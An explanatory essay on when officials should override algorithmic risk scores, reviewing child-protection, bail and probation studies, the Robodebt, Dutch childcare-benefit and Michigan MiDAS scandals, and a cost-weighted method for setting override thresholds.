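The judge should not necessarily have deferred more to the tool, because the 2020 analysis suggested that its recommendations might be unnecessarily harsh unless a community considered missed court dates and new offenses very harmful. Grimon and Mills also point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, a study of one judge could have found that overrides help or that they do harm, depending on the judge.

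*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in research on how judges respond to advice and how their responses vary between judges.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed new reports and agreed on which families to investigate. The teams could see the tool's score, from 1 to 20, only for a randomly chosen set of families. Families reported again stayed in the same group.

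The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records. This largely solved the problem of missing outcomes, since a child who breaks an arm can appear in those records whether or not anyone from the county has visited. The group without scores had about 166 hospital admissions for injury per 1,000 children, and the group with scores had about 132, which is 21% lower. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower in the group with scores, and the corresponding probability was just under 5%. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way of combining them.

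The tool achieved this by helping teams choose better among children with similar scores, not by getting workers to do what the scores suggested. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, which suggests the teams had become better at recognizing safe cases.

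Part of the explanation is that the tool used several hundred facts about a family's past but nothing about the current allegation, because the text of the call never reached the state's servers. A child with a long history could therefore score 20 even when the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, and one with no history could score low when the caller described sexual abuse, which the county must investigate. The county trained its workers on examples like these before the trial. Another investigation might also have achieved little for the roughly 30% of the highest-scoring children who had already had one within the past year.

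The teams' notes suggest how they used the score. With a score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention family structure, such as siblings and custody, and about four points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. At the invented hotline, the housing officer's news that a violent partner had moved out was this kind of change. Almost all of the reduction in harm occurred in complicated cases, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty.

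The researchers couldn't let the tool decide alone, because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score, so they simulated it. They assumed that the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, generously to the tool, that no child would be worse off for missing an investigation that workers had carried out. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the tool alone still did slightly worse than the workers who used it, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. This suggests that the workers' disagreements with the scores did no measurable harm and probably did some good.

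They also asked whether the county should have made investigation compulsory for children who scored 20, the highest possible score. Among children with that score who were not investigated, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers had not seen the score, and about 0.1 above when they had. This suggests that workers who saw the score and still decided against a visit were usually right, and that forcing them to go would have used up visits for little benefit.

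The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who didn't, so it tested the whole arrangement, not individual overrides. Seeing any score may have reminded workers to think about family history. Earlier drafts of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in differences between demographic groups, but that result depended on a software error, and the corrected estimates could be due to chance. A similar trial in another agency, disrupted by the pandemic, was too small to show whether children came to less harm.

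### Probation officers who raise the risk level

Overrides seem easier to test in probation. Most people whom officers assess live in the community, so researchers can see who gets arrested again, whatever the officer decided. They can then check whether the risk level after an override predicts arrests better than the tool's original level.

Overrides usually don't improve decisions. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a 2020 study of nearly 260,000 people on US federal supervision, found that officers' changes did not improve the tool's predictions. In Québec, staff overrode a youth risk assessment in about a third of 597 cases, nearly always to raise the risk level, without improving predictions. In a set of more than 40,000 people in Ontario, officers changed 15.4% of risk levels, raising them in 94.1% of those cases. Earlier Ontario research found that such overrides made the tool's predictions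 worse.

These results are consistent, but they support a weaker conclusion than critics of overrides sometimes draw. Researchers typically measure prediction by how often people who reoffended had higher risk levels than people who did not. Suppose an officer uses a policy override to place a man with a 5% chance of committing another serious sexual offense at a higher risk level than a shoplifter with a 40% chance of stealing again. The policy allows this, but it makes the levels worse at predicting arrests. Researchers would count it as a failed prediction, even though the officer wasn't trying to rank people by their chance of reoffending.

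Close supervision may also make an officer's warning look mistaken by preventing an offense, or correct by revealing one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The results are stronger evidence against overrides in which the officer judges a person more likely to reoffend than the score implies. That judgment is a prediction, so these overrides should improve the risk levels if officers predict well. A study that separated these professional overrides from policy overrides would be more informative than one that combined them. The direction of the changes is another reason for doubt, because we would expect officers correcting a reasonably accurate tool to lower many of the levels they change.

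### When disagreement helps

The main field studies cover different officials, tools and measures of success:

| Setting | Decisions from | What officials knew that the tool didn't | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline | 2016–2017 | The caller's account, and records that the tool had misread | Staff often investigated when a score was wrongly low, but less often resisted one that was wrongly high |
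| Colorado child protection | 2020–2022 | The current allegation | Injuries fell, although workers didn't follow the scores |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | 2016–2020 | Some personal circumstances and details of the charge | Overrides made decisions worse for 90% of judges and better for 10% |
| US federal supervision | Published in 2020 | What officers learned about each person | Overrides did not improve prediction |

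A pessimist can argue that the bail and federal supervision studies are the ones in the table that directly compare overrides with the tool's own output, and that overrides generally didn't help in either, even though the law gave the bail judges the same goal as the tool. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of private employers in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. On this view, the child-protection studies show that workers are good at deciding which families to visit, but not that they know when a score is wrong.

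Optimists about overrides can argue that bail is an unusually favorable setting for an algorithm. The outcome is narrow, the best predictors are already in the court's records, and the judge has little to add. By contrast, a hotline worker hears the allegation itself, which may matter more than anything in the family's history. Most decisions for which agencies want tools also involve several aims, and the score addresses only some of them. Optimists can also point out that even in the bail study, a tenth of the judges beat the tool.

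The two readings are compatible if the value of an override depends on what the official knows. In Colorado, workers had a lot of relevant information that the tool lacked, and they knew it. Grimon and Mills connect this with a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people and algorithms work best together when the people have more expertise in the task and know where that expertise lies. They also suggest that an agency may gain by keeping some information out of the tool, because officials then have a clear job to do. It is risky to generalize this from one trial, since a tool with less information could also mislead officials who don't supply what is missing.

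Extra information improves an official's override only if it bears on the outcome and the official has some idea of how strongly. The less skilled bail judges had as much extra information as the skilled ones, but using it made their decisions worse. An out-of-state address, for example, was a weak predictor of whether a defendant would come to court. A defendant's race appeared on the report given to judges but not in the tool's calculation, so an instruction to "consider what the tool leaves out" would have covered race.

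How officials reach a decision may also matter. Colorado's workers discussed each case in a group and had to agree, while Allegheny's could check the original records. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams made fairer decisions with the tool, but the county had not assigned team sizes at random. No study in the table compares officials who decide alone with officials who decide together, so it is still only a plausible guess that discussion helps.

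Somewhat better evidence supports giving officials a structured way to disagree with a tool. The Static-99 is a widely used questionnaire that estimates whether men convicted of sexual offenses will offend again. When supervising officers overrode it on their own judgment, they often disagreed about which cases called for an override, and accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy improved when officers instead based their changes on a second assessment, which covered risk factors that earlier research had linked to reoffending.

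## Who is held responsible when a wrong recommendation is followed?

Several people contribute to a wrong decision before an official accepts it. Someone wrote the tool's rules, someone else approved them, and managers told staff what to do with the output. Three governments have had to decide which of these people to hold responsible after their computer systems led them to wrongly demand money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Australia's system generated welfare debts, the Dutch one flagged parents who received childcare benefits, and Michigan's produced fraud accusations against unemployed people.

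### How Robodebt calculated its debts

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, ran a scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave a total for a year or a period of employment. The scheme spread this total evenly over the fortnights, a method known as *income averaging*. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) points out that averaging is accurate only for people with a regular, consistent income.

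Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year, all from a full-time job during the first 13 fortnights. She then goes back to college and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13. For simplicity, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$400 a fortnight.

| While she was on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
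| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$300 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$3,900 |

Under Robodebt, the government could pursue someone for A$3,900 even if she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, was in a similar situation. According to Austaxpolicy, she later testified that the mistake was "really obvious", because she had worked for six months and then stopped to study.

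Anyone who looked at such a file could have seen the same thing. Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff could use legal powers to obtain pay slips or bank statements on a recipient's behalf. Robodebt made recipients find the evidence themselves, sometimes for periods several years earlier. If they couldn't, or never received the letter, the system automatically applied the averaged figure. Managers also told compliance officers to stop looking at files they already had, according to the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt*. Information Age reports that the aim was to carry out as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually did in a year.

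Staff objected from the beginning. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department that ran Centrelink, raised concerns that nobody had tested the proposal. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded. Another officer testified that managers had told staff it was not their role to question policy, and had ranked them by the calls they made and the debts they raised. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions in which staff wrote that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. Those submissions may reflect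 hindsight, since the scheme had collapsed by then, but Collins and Taylor objected at the time.

### Whom Australia blamed

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, opens with that passage. The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. According to Santow and Sacher (2026), addressing the injustice eventually cost taxpayers about A$2 billion.

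The Australian Public Service Commission then investigated 16 current and former officials. It found that 12 of them had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Its *Inquiry outcomes* lists 42 failures of care and diligence, 38 failures to uphold the service's values, ten failures of honesty or integrity, and seven instances of giving false or misleading information.

Two former department heads accounted for 25 of the breaches. Kathryn Campbell had 12, including failing to seek legal advice and to respond adequately to whistleblowers. The New Daily (2024) reports that she also caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that the debts might be wrong. Renée Leon had 13. According to AAP, the Australian news agency, she was disappointed with the decision and stood by her efforts to get definitive legal advice and end the program.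 The commission did not name the other ten, but it described the group's roles as designing, implementing and monitoring the scheme.

The recommended sanctions were demotions, a pay cut, fines and reprimands. They applied only to people who still worked for the government, because the law does not allow sanctions against those who have left. Some of those who left might well have been dismissed had they stayed. The rule therefore gives a senior official who expects an adverse finding a reason to retire early.

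The last major investigation, by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, ended in March 2026. The *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) covered six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager in Centrelink's parent department, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. According to Information Age, he knew of advice from the year before that averaging would need a change in the law. The report also found that Serena Wilson, another senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, the independent official who investigates complaints about government, in 2017.

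The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison. The Point (2026) reports that the Greens complained that the scheme's "architects" had escaped.

### Overrides could not make the scheme lawful

Suppose Centrelink had let its officers check every file and told them to override the tool and raise no debt if the person had done all the year's work before going on benefits. That rule would have spared Amato, but not a waiter who worked irregular shifts all year while receiving a partial benefit, because only his pay slips could show what he earned each fortnight.

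A debt based only on averaged income had no legal basis, even if the amount was about right, because Centrelink needed evidence of what the person had actually earned in the fortnights concerned. If officers had overridden only the most obvious cases, all the other unlawful debts would have remained, and the scheme might have looked careful enough to continue. To catch every unlawful debt, officers would have needed an instruction never to rely on averaging alone. Following that instruction would in effect have abolished the scheme case by case, and a manager willing to issue it could simply have shut the scheme down.

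Staff therefore needed a way to get the legal problem to someone with the power and the duty to act on it. They did report it, but mostly to people who were responsible for the scheme's success. The Australian Public Service Commission's taskforce later advised agencies to let staff escalate concerns outside their usual reporting line. This would have helped, but outside scrutiny can also fail. The Ombudsman, which was outside the department, investigated Robodebt, but Wilson misled the investigation. The government acted on the legal problem only after a recipient took it to court.

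Escalating a concern can also be risky. *Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer on the scheme, is suing the government over alleged mistreatment after she raised concerns.

### An Australian tool that assessors cannot override

In a more recent Australian dispute, an override would help more directly. Since November 2025, assessors have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets an older person's level of care funding from information the assessor collects. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, many people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened were placed at a lower level of support, and assessors could not change the result. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time of a Senate inquiry.

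An assessor who has met a frail woman may know that the tool's result is wrong for her, even if the tool is lawful and works well for most people. In July 2026, iTnews reported that the Senate had passed a bill to make the tool "support, not replace" the assessor's professional judgment, but the lower house had not yet passed it. Allegheny County describes its screening tool in almost the same words, and neither wording includes guidance on when to override the tool.

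Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, although the Royal Commission asked it to consider one. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on September 7 (Chaney, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government's disability insurance bill, as drafted, would allow computers to exercise discretion and make evaluative judgments. Santow and Sacher criticized it for having so few safeguards. Parliament passed the bill in August (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026).

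### The Dutch parents who had to repay everything

The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, began using a risk model in 2013 to choose applications for officials to check manually. Amnesty International (2021) reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the official who checked a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score. The official had to look for something wrong without knowing why the model had chosen that application.

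The paperwork was complicated, so it often contained errors or gaps. The administration then applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a mother had received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her share of the fees, she had to repay the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the administration could ask for a proportionate amount.

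An override criterion could have helped when officials were deciding whom to suspect. For example, the administration could have told them to treat an application as sound unless the file itself contained a specific discrepancy. They could then have cleared parents who had nothing against them except a score. But the criterion would not have helped the mother with the missing €200, because her file did contain a discrepancy. An official who demanded €10,000 from her was applying the rule as the courts then understood it.

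One of the administration's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice, and parliament did not see her memo until 2020. Like Robodebt's critics, she had identified the problem but had no power to make anyone respond.

The parents were the first to suffer, and some lost their homes or jobs. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later. Recognized victims became entitled to at least €30,000 each from public funds. The data protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million, but that money stayed within the state. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation.

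### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. It sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, which was Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. If the figures disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without a staff member looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest.

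The state later reviewed about 22,400 fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself and concluded that 93% were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,200 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. The gap suggests that staff stopped some mistakes, though they may also have handled a different mix of cases. Even so, an agency cannot rely on its staff as a safeguard when 44% of the fraud findings they help make are wrong.

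Of the three programs, MiDAS could have benefited most from an override criterion. Fraud requires intent, and two sets of figures can disagree because an employer made a typing error. The agency could have told staff to reject a fraud finding unless the file contained evidence that the claimant had knowingly given false information. Most of the wrong accusations would probably have failed that test. But staff could have applied it only to cases that reached them, and the agency had cut roughly a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS.

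Michigan collected the money by docking wages and seizing tax refunds. It later returned about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. The agency's director moved to another post in 2017.

### Blame without a benchmark

These three governments mostly ended up blaming rules and managers. Officials who see a score when deciding individual cases are in a different position, because each decision is linked to a named official.

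Suppose that the housing officer's news at the invented hotline lowers the boy's risk of serious harm from 30% to 10%, and that a hundred workers face the same facts about a hundred different children and all close the report. They all decided correctly under the county's 20% cut-off, but about ten of the children will still come to serious harm. Each of those ten workers will have a file showing that the tool recommended an investigation, the worker overrode it and a child was seriously harmed. The other ninety files will look unremarkable, and probably nobody will open them.

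Following a recommendation can also go wrong. If the software misses a violent man's record and gives a low score, a worker who closes the report may later be told that any competent person would have questioned the score. The instruction "you may override" permitted this decision as well as the other ten, so a reviewer can again judge the worker only by what happened to the child.

Doctors have a better defense than hotline workers. Under a test that English courts have used since 1957, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. A hotline worker has no comparable body of opinion on when to disregard a score, because hardly any agency has tried to develop one. The worker can write down reasons at the time, and a fair reviewer should give them weight, but two fair reviewers could still disagree about whether a housing officer's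 remark was enough reason to disregard the score.

Fear of blame gives an official good reason to follow the tool, as Albright suggested it did for Kentucky's judges. A clear criterion for overriding the tool wouldn't remove that fear entirely, because newspapers and politicians will judge by the outcome regardless of the manual. The criterion would help most in a disciplinary hearing or a court, where someone has to give reasons for blaming the official.

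### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. She named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

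After Robodebt, the named findings were all against senior people rather than compliance officers. The Australian Public Service Commission repeatedly saw very senior leaders blame their peers, their own bosses and, "most disappointingly", their junior staff, but the investigators didn't accept this. The most prominent consequences in the Netherlands and Michigan also fell on ministers and an agency director.

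The three cases are a weak test of Elish's idea, though, because it concerns people who appear to be in control. Robodebt and MiDAS had removed most of those people, so there were few junior officials to blame. Welfare recipients and unemployed workers had to prove the computer wrong. Robodebt also received unusually close scrutiny, from a Royal Commission that heard 115 witnesses.

When a single case goes badly, the blame often falls on the people closest to it. After an eight-year-old boy was killed in Los Angeles County in 2013, prosecutors charged two child-protection workers and two supervisors with child abuse and falsifying records. A court threw out the charges in 2020. The case shows why a hotline worker might worry more about prosecution than a department head would. It isn't evidence that a tool shifted blame onto the four, because it was about how they had handled the family and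 its records, not about an override.

### Who answers for a Canadian visa delay?

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithmic tool to sort visitor visa applications by complexity. The tool can find some applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse anyone. To keep the tool from influencing officers, the department takes the unusual step of not showing them the tool's sorting rules or analysis. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official account of this system with what applicants wrote about the process on Reddit.

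If the analysis is hidden, it can't easily sway the officer, and nobody can fairly blame the officer for ignoring a warning that never appeared. But an officer who doesn't know why the tool sent an application to the slow queue also can't notice if the reason was bad. An officer who reviews a positive finding may correct it if new information comes up, without learning whether the tool's rules caused the mistake.

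Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the official account and applicants' experience. First, the department and its outside reviewers praised the tool as easy to interpret, while applicants had to guess what officers wanted. One person who declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours was refused a transit visa, partly for having too little money. Second, applicants suspected that nationality and travel history affected their treatment, which the official documents barely discuss. Third, the department rated the tool's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but applicants wrote about delays that disrupted jobs, weddings and family visits.

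Delays matter most for responsibility because officers don't control the queue. If an officer refuses a visa, the applicant can at least identify a decision and challenge it. But if the tool puts an application in a slow queue and the applicant's mother misses a wedding, no officer chose that outcome. Any responsibility for the delay therefore has to rest with the department that designed the sorting and staffed the queues.

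The evidence about applicants is limited. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts collected were specifically about visitor visas, and people who post about immigration on Reddit are probably more worried than most. Applicants also could not tell how much of a delay was due to the tool. The study did not interview officers or examine how the department assigns blame, so it shows how hard it is to trace responsibility from outside the department, but not what happens to an officer who makes a mistake.

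### Could a written standard protect the wrong people?

A written standard could give officials the benchmark they lack, but it could also let a worker who has ticked "considered all relevant information" escape blame for a careless decision. An agency could also use the standard to blame its staff. If the standard requires officials to check every score, managers can blame whoever failed to check, even if the managers allowed only two minutes per case.

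Robodebt partly supports this objection. The Australian Public Service Commission's taskforce found that officials too often treated compliance with rules as proof that they had behaved ethically. The officials cited clean audits, security clearances and careers without technical breaches. Few had seriously asked whether it was right to make poor people disprove a debt calculated from averaged income. More rules of the same kind might have given officials more evidence of compliance to cite.

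But the lack of a detailed standard did make it harder to hold officials to account. Most of the 97 breaches were of general duties, such as acting with care and diligence. Those duties supported findings against senior officials, but only after a Royal Commission and another year of investigation, and by then many of the officials had left. A more specific duty, such as getting written legal approval before changing how a debt is calculated, would have made the failure much easier to prove and perhaps to notice in time.

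How much a standard protects officials depends on how much weight it gives to compliance. Compliance could count in an official's favor without settling whether they are responsible, so that someone who recorded an honest reason is in a better position than someone who only ticked a box. The standard also needs to require the agency to give staff enough time for each review and to respond promptly when they report a fault. Then, if an official misses an error because they had two minutes to read a forty-page file, whoever later examines the case has grounds to blame the agency.

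## How could a threshold for overriding be worked out?

The simplest way to set a criterion for overriding is to decide how much worse it is to leave a child in danger than to send an investigator to a family that doesn't need one.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose the invented county decides that missing a child who will come to serious harm is nine times as bad as a needless visit. Count a needless visit as a loss of 1, and call the probability of serious harm *p*. Closing the report then has an expected loss of 9*p*, and visiting has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Visiting is better when

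*9p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.*

For example, suppose ten families each have a risk of exactly 10%. Visiting all of them means nine needless visits, a loss of 9, while visiting none means missing one child, which is also a loss of 9.

The worker should therefore visit many families who are probably safe. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula, in which the costs need not be in money. It gives a similar example from banking, where refusing a large card payment can be rational even if the payment is most likely legitimate.

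Medical researchers also use this reasoning in reverse. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, whoever chose the county's 20% cut-off was treating a missed child as four times as bad as a needless visit, perhaps without realizing it. A county that considers a missed child nine times as bad should lower its cut-off to 10%, and will then need more investigators.

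The nine should include only harm that a visit would prevent. Suppose serious harm is as bad as the cost of ten visits. If a visit always prevented it, visiting an unsafe family would avoid harm equal to ten visits at the cost of one, a net gain of nine. If visits worked only half the time, the average net gain would be four, and the threshold would rise to 20%. Elkan warns that people easily make mistakes of this kind when they measure costs from different starting points. One published table of lending costs gave a loss of 0 for refusing a bad borrower and 1 for refusing a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

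### What the housing officer's news is worth

The tool puts the boy's risk at 30%. If that is accurate, 30 of every 100 families with this score are unsafe, meaning that the child will come to serious harm, and 70 are safe. Suppose that a violent partner has recently moved out of 42 of the safe families (60%) and three of the unsafe ones (10%). A worker who learns that this has happened in the boy's family knows that it is one of those 45. The risk is therefore 3 in 45, or about 6.7%, so the worker should override the tool and close the report.

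Suppose the partner has moved out of nine of the 30 unsafe families, so the news is only twice as common in safe families. The risk is 9 out of 51, or about 17.6%, and the worker should send an investigator. Under the old 20% cut-off, the same news would have justified closing the report, so the worker can't settle the case without knowing how the county weighs the two kinds of mistake.

Odds make the calculation quicker. A risk of 30% is odds of 30 to 70. Dividing the 30 by six gives 5 to 70, which is again 6.7%. The same method shows how strong a reassuring fact has to be before it brings the risk down to the 10% threshold:

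| Tool's estimate | How many times as common the fact must be in safe families |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 70% | 21 |

The same reasoning can also justify overriding a low estimate. If the tool estimates a 5% chance that a family is unsafe, the worker should still visit after learning something alarming that is at least 2.1 times as common in unsafe families as in safe ones.

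The housing officer could also be mistaken. Suppose housing officers report that a man has left in 90% of cases where he has and 10% of cases where he hasn't. Even if a real departure is six times as common in safe families, a *report* of one is only about 3.2 times as common. The risk falls to 11.7%, just above the threshold, so the worker should send an investigator or, if there is time, phone to confirm the move.

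### Facts the tool has already counted

If the tool had used a record of the man's new address, its 30% estimate would already reflect his departure. A worker who divided the odds by six again would close reports that seemed to carry a 6.7% risk when the real risk was 30%.

To avoid this double-counting, the worker needs to ask whether, among families with the same score, the fact is still more common in safe ones. If the tool has made full use of the fact, it won't be, and the estimate should stay at 30%. The tool may also have used the fact indirectly. For example, it may have no data on the move but use police callouts, which tend to stop when a violent man leaves. The news might then be twice as common in safe families with this score, instead of six times.

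Knowing that a violent partner has left still changes the risk estimate, even though the developers fitted the tool to old cases in which some violent partners had also left. In the first example, the 30% is an average across 45 families whose partner has gone, with a risk of 6.7%, and 55 whose partner hasn't, with a risk of 49%. The worker can tell which group a family belongs to from information the tool doesn't use.

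Economists call the habit of treating overlapping evidence as independent *correlation neglect*. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show mathematically that a better tool can make people with this habit less accurate if much of its evidence is already known to them, because they then count more evidence twice. Trusting the tool too little can partly offset this. The researchers also analyzed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. The participants gave the chatbot's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but it overlapped too little with their own to measure well whether they were double-counting. The danger for officials is therefore better supported by theory than by this experiment.

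Other research suggests that people don't naturally ask what the tool is missing. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had information it lacked, and this raised their errors by 20–61%. If a hotline worker with this habit guessed 10% and the tool estimated 30%, the worker might settle on 20%. That would be too far from the tool's estimate if the worker had no new information, and possibly too close to it if the worker had decisive information.

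Showing participants which inputs the algorithm used cut errors by 25%, even when its workings stayed hidden. Getting them to depart from it only on the basis of their private information cut errors by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly proposes asking people how far the algorithm's forecast should move because of information it didn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. In the paper's models, this produces more accurate predictions because people are inconsistent. Forecasting sales is very different from child protection, but an agency could easily add this question to the screen its hotline staff use.

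### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a good override in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the movies tonight. Then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, so it would be unreasonable to keep believing the 90% estimate.

If a newly broken leg is 50 times as common among people who stay home as among those who go out, learning that someone has one lowers the probability that they will go out from 90% to about 15%. The example is persuasive because the broken leg is easy to verify, isn't included in the equation, and nearly settles whether the person will go out.

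Meehl also warned that people who are free to make exceptions make too many. Most facts that strike an official as special, such as the out-of-state addresses that misled some bail judges, are much weaker grounds for an override than a broken leg. The housing officer's news is somewhere in between. It bears directly on the violence in the family's earlier reports, but it is secondhand, the man could come back, and it doesn't explain why the boy is hungry now.

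Some psychologists of Meehl's time rejected the starting figure as well. Gordon Allport called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to infer one delinquent's chances of reoffending from the rate for a group. He had a point, since the 30% describes families with similar records and the boy may differ from them in many ways. But the worker needs some initial estimate, and a worker who ignores the group will probably rely on a vaguer memory of similar families.

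### What the agency has to supply

No worker can do all this during a call without help. The agency needs to provide a score that means what it appears to mean, a list of the tool's inputs, and the cost weights.

A tool is *calibrated* if its estimates match how often harm occurs. If the true figure for the boy's group were 15%, news that was twice as common in safe families would lower the risk to 8.1%, and the worker should close the report instead of visiting. A tool can rank families well and still be badly calibrated. Elkan notes that one common type of model usually puts cases in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 100%. Allegheny's scores aren't probabilities, so the county would have to publish the observed rate of harm for each score before its workers could use this method.

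The list of inputs should be specific enough for a worker to check a fact against it. "Police data" is too vague, but from "police callouts to the child's address in the past two years, updated monthly", the worker could see that last week's callout may be missing.

The agency can also estimate how strong the most common facts are by reading old files with similar scores, but it needs many of them. If 100 files produced the numbers in the first example, the true ratio could plausibly be from 2 to 18, a range that could support either decision. With 1,000 files, the range would be roughly 4.3 to 8.5, all above the 3.9 needed. Even then, some outcomes will be missing from the files.

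In medicine, individuals often choose how much weight to give each kind of error. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. That makes sense when a patient is deciding about his own biopsy. But if one hotline worker treats a missed child as four times as bad as a needless visit and another as nine times as bad, a family with a risk of 17.6% gets a visit only if the second worker takes the call. Fear of blame may also distort the weights workers choose. The agency's leaders should therefore choose the weights and defend them in public.

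The result could be a short instruction. For example, at a displayed risk of 30%, a worker could close the report only if they knew a reliable fact that the tool hadn't used and that is at least four times as common in safe families with that score as in unsafe ones. Two workers could still disagree about whether the housing officer's news meets this standard, but a supervisor would know what they were disagreeing about.

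### When overrides are scarce

An official who can override only a few times has to consider later cases as well as the current one. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this problem using homeless services. Two households arrive at a time, and the caseworker has one place to give. The standing policy gives it to the needier household. An override gives it to the other, which is worthwhile if that household would benefit more. The number of overrides is limited, for example by the supply of housing or how many exceptions managers will tolerate.

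In the basic model, neediness doesn't predict who would benefit more, so an override would produce a gain in half of all cases. Suppose the caseworker has one override left. Suppose also that the gains, when they occur, average 10 on some scale of welfare and follow an *exponential distribution*, in which larger gains are rarer.

- **One case left.** There is nothing to save the override for, so the caseworker should use it for any gain at all. The threshold is 0. Before the case arrives, the override is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.
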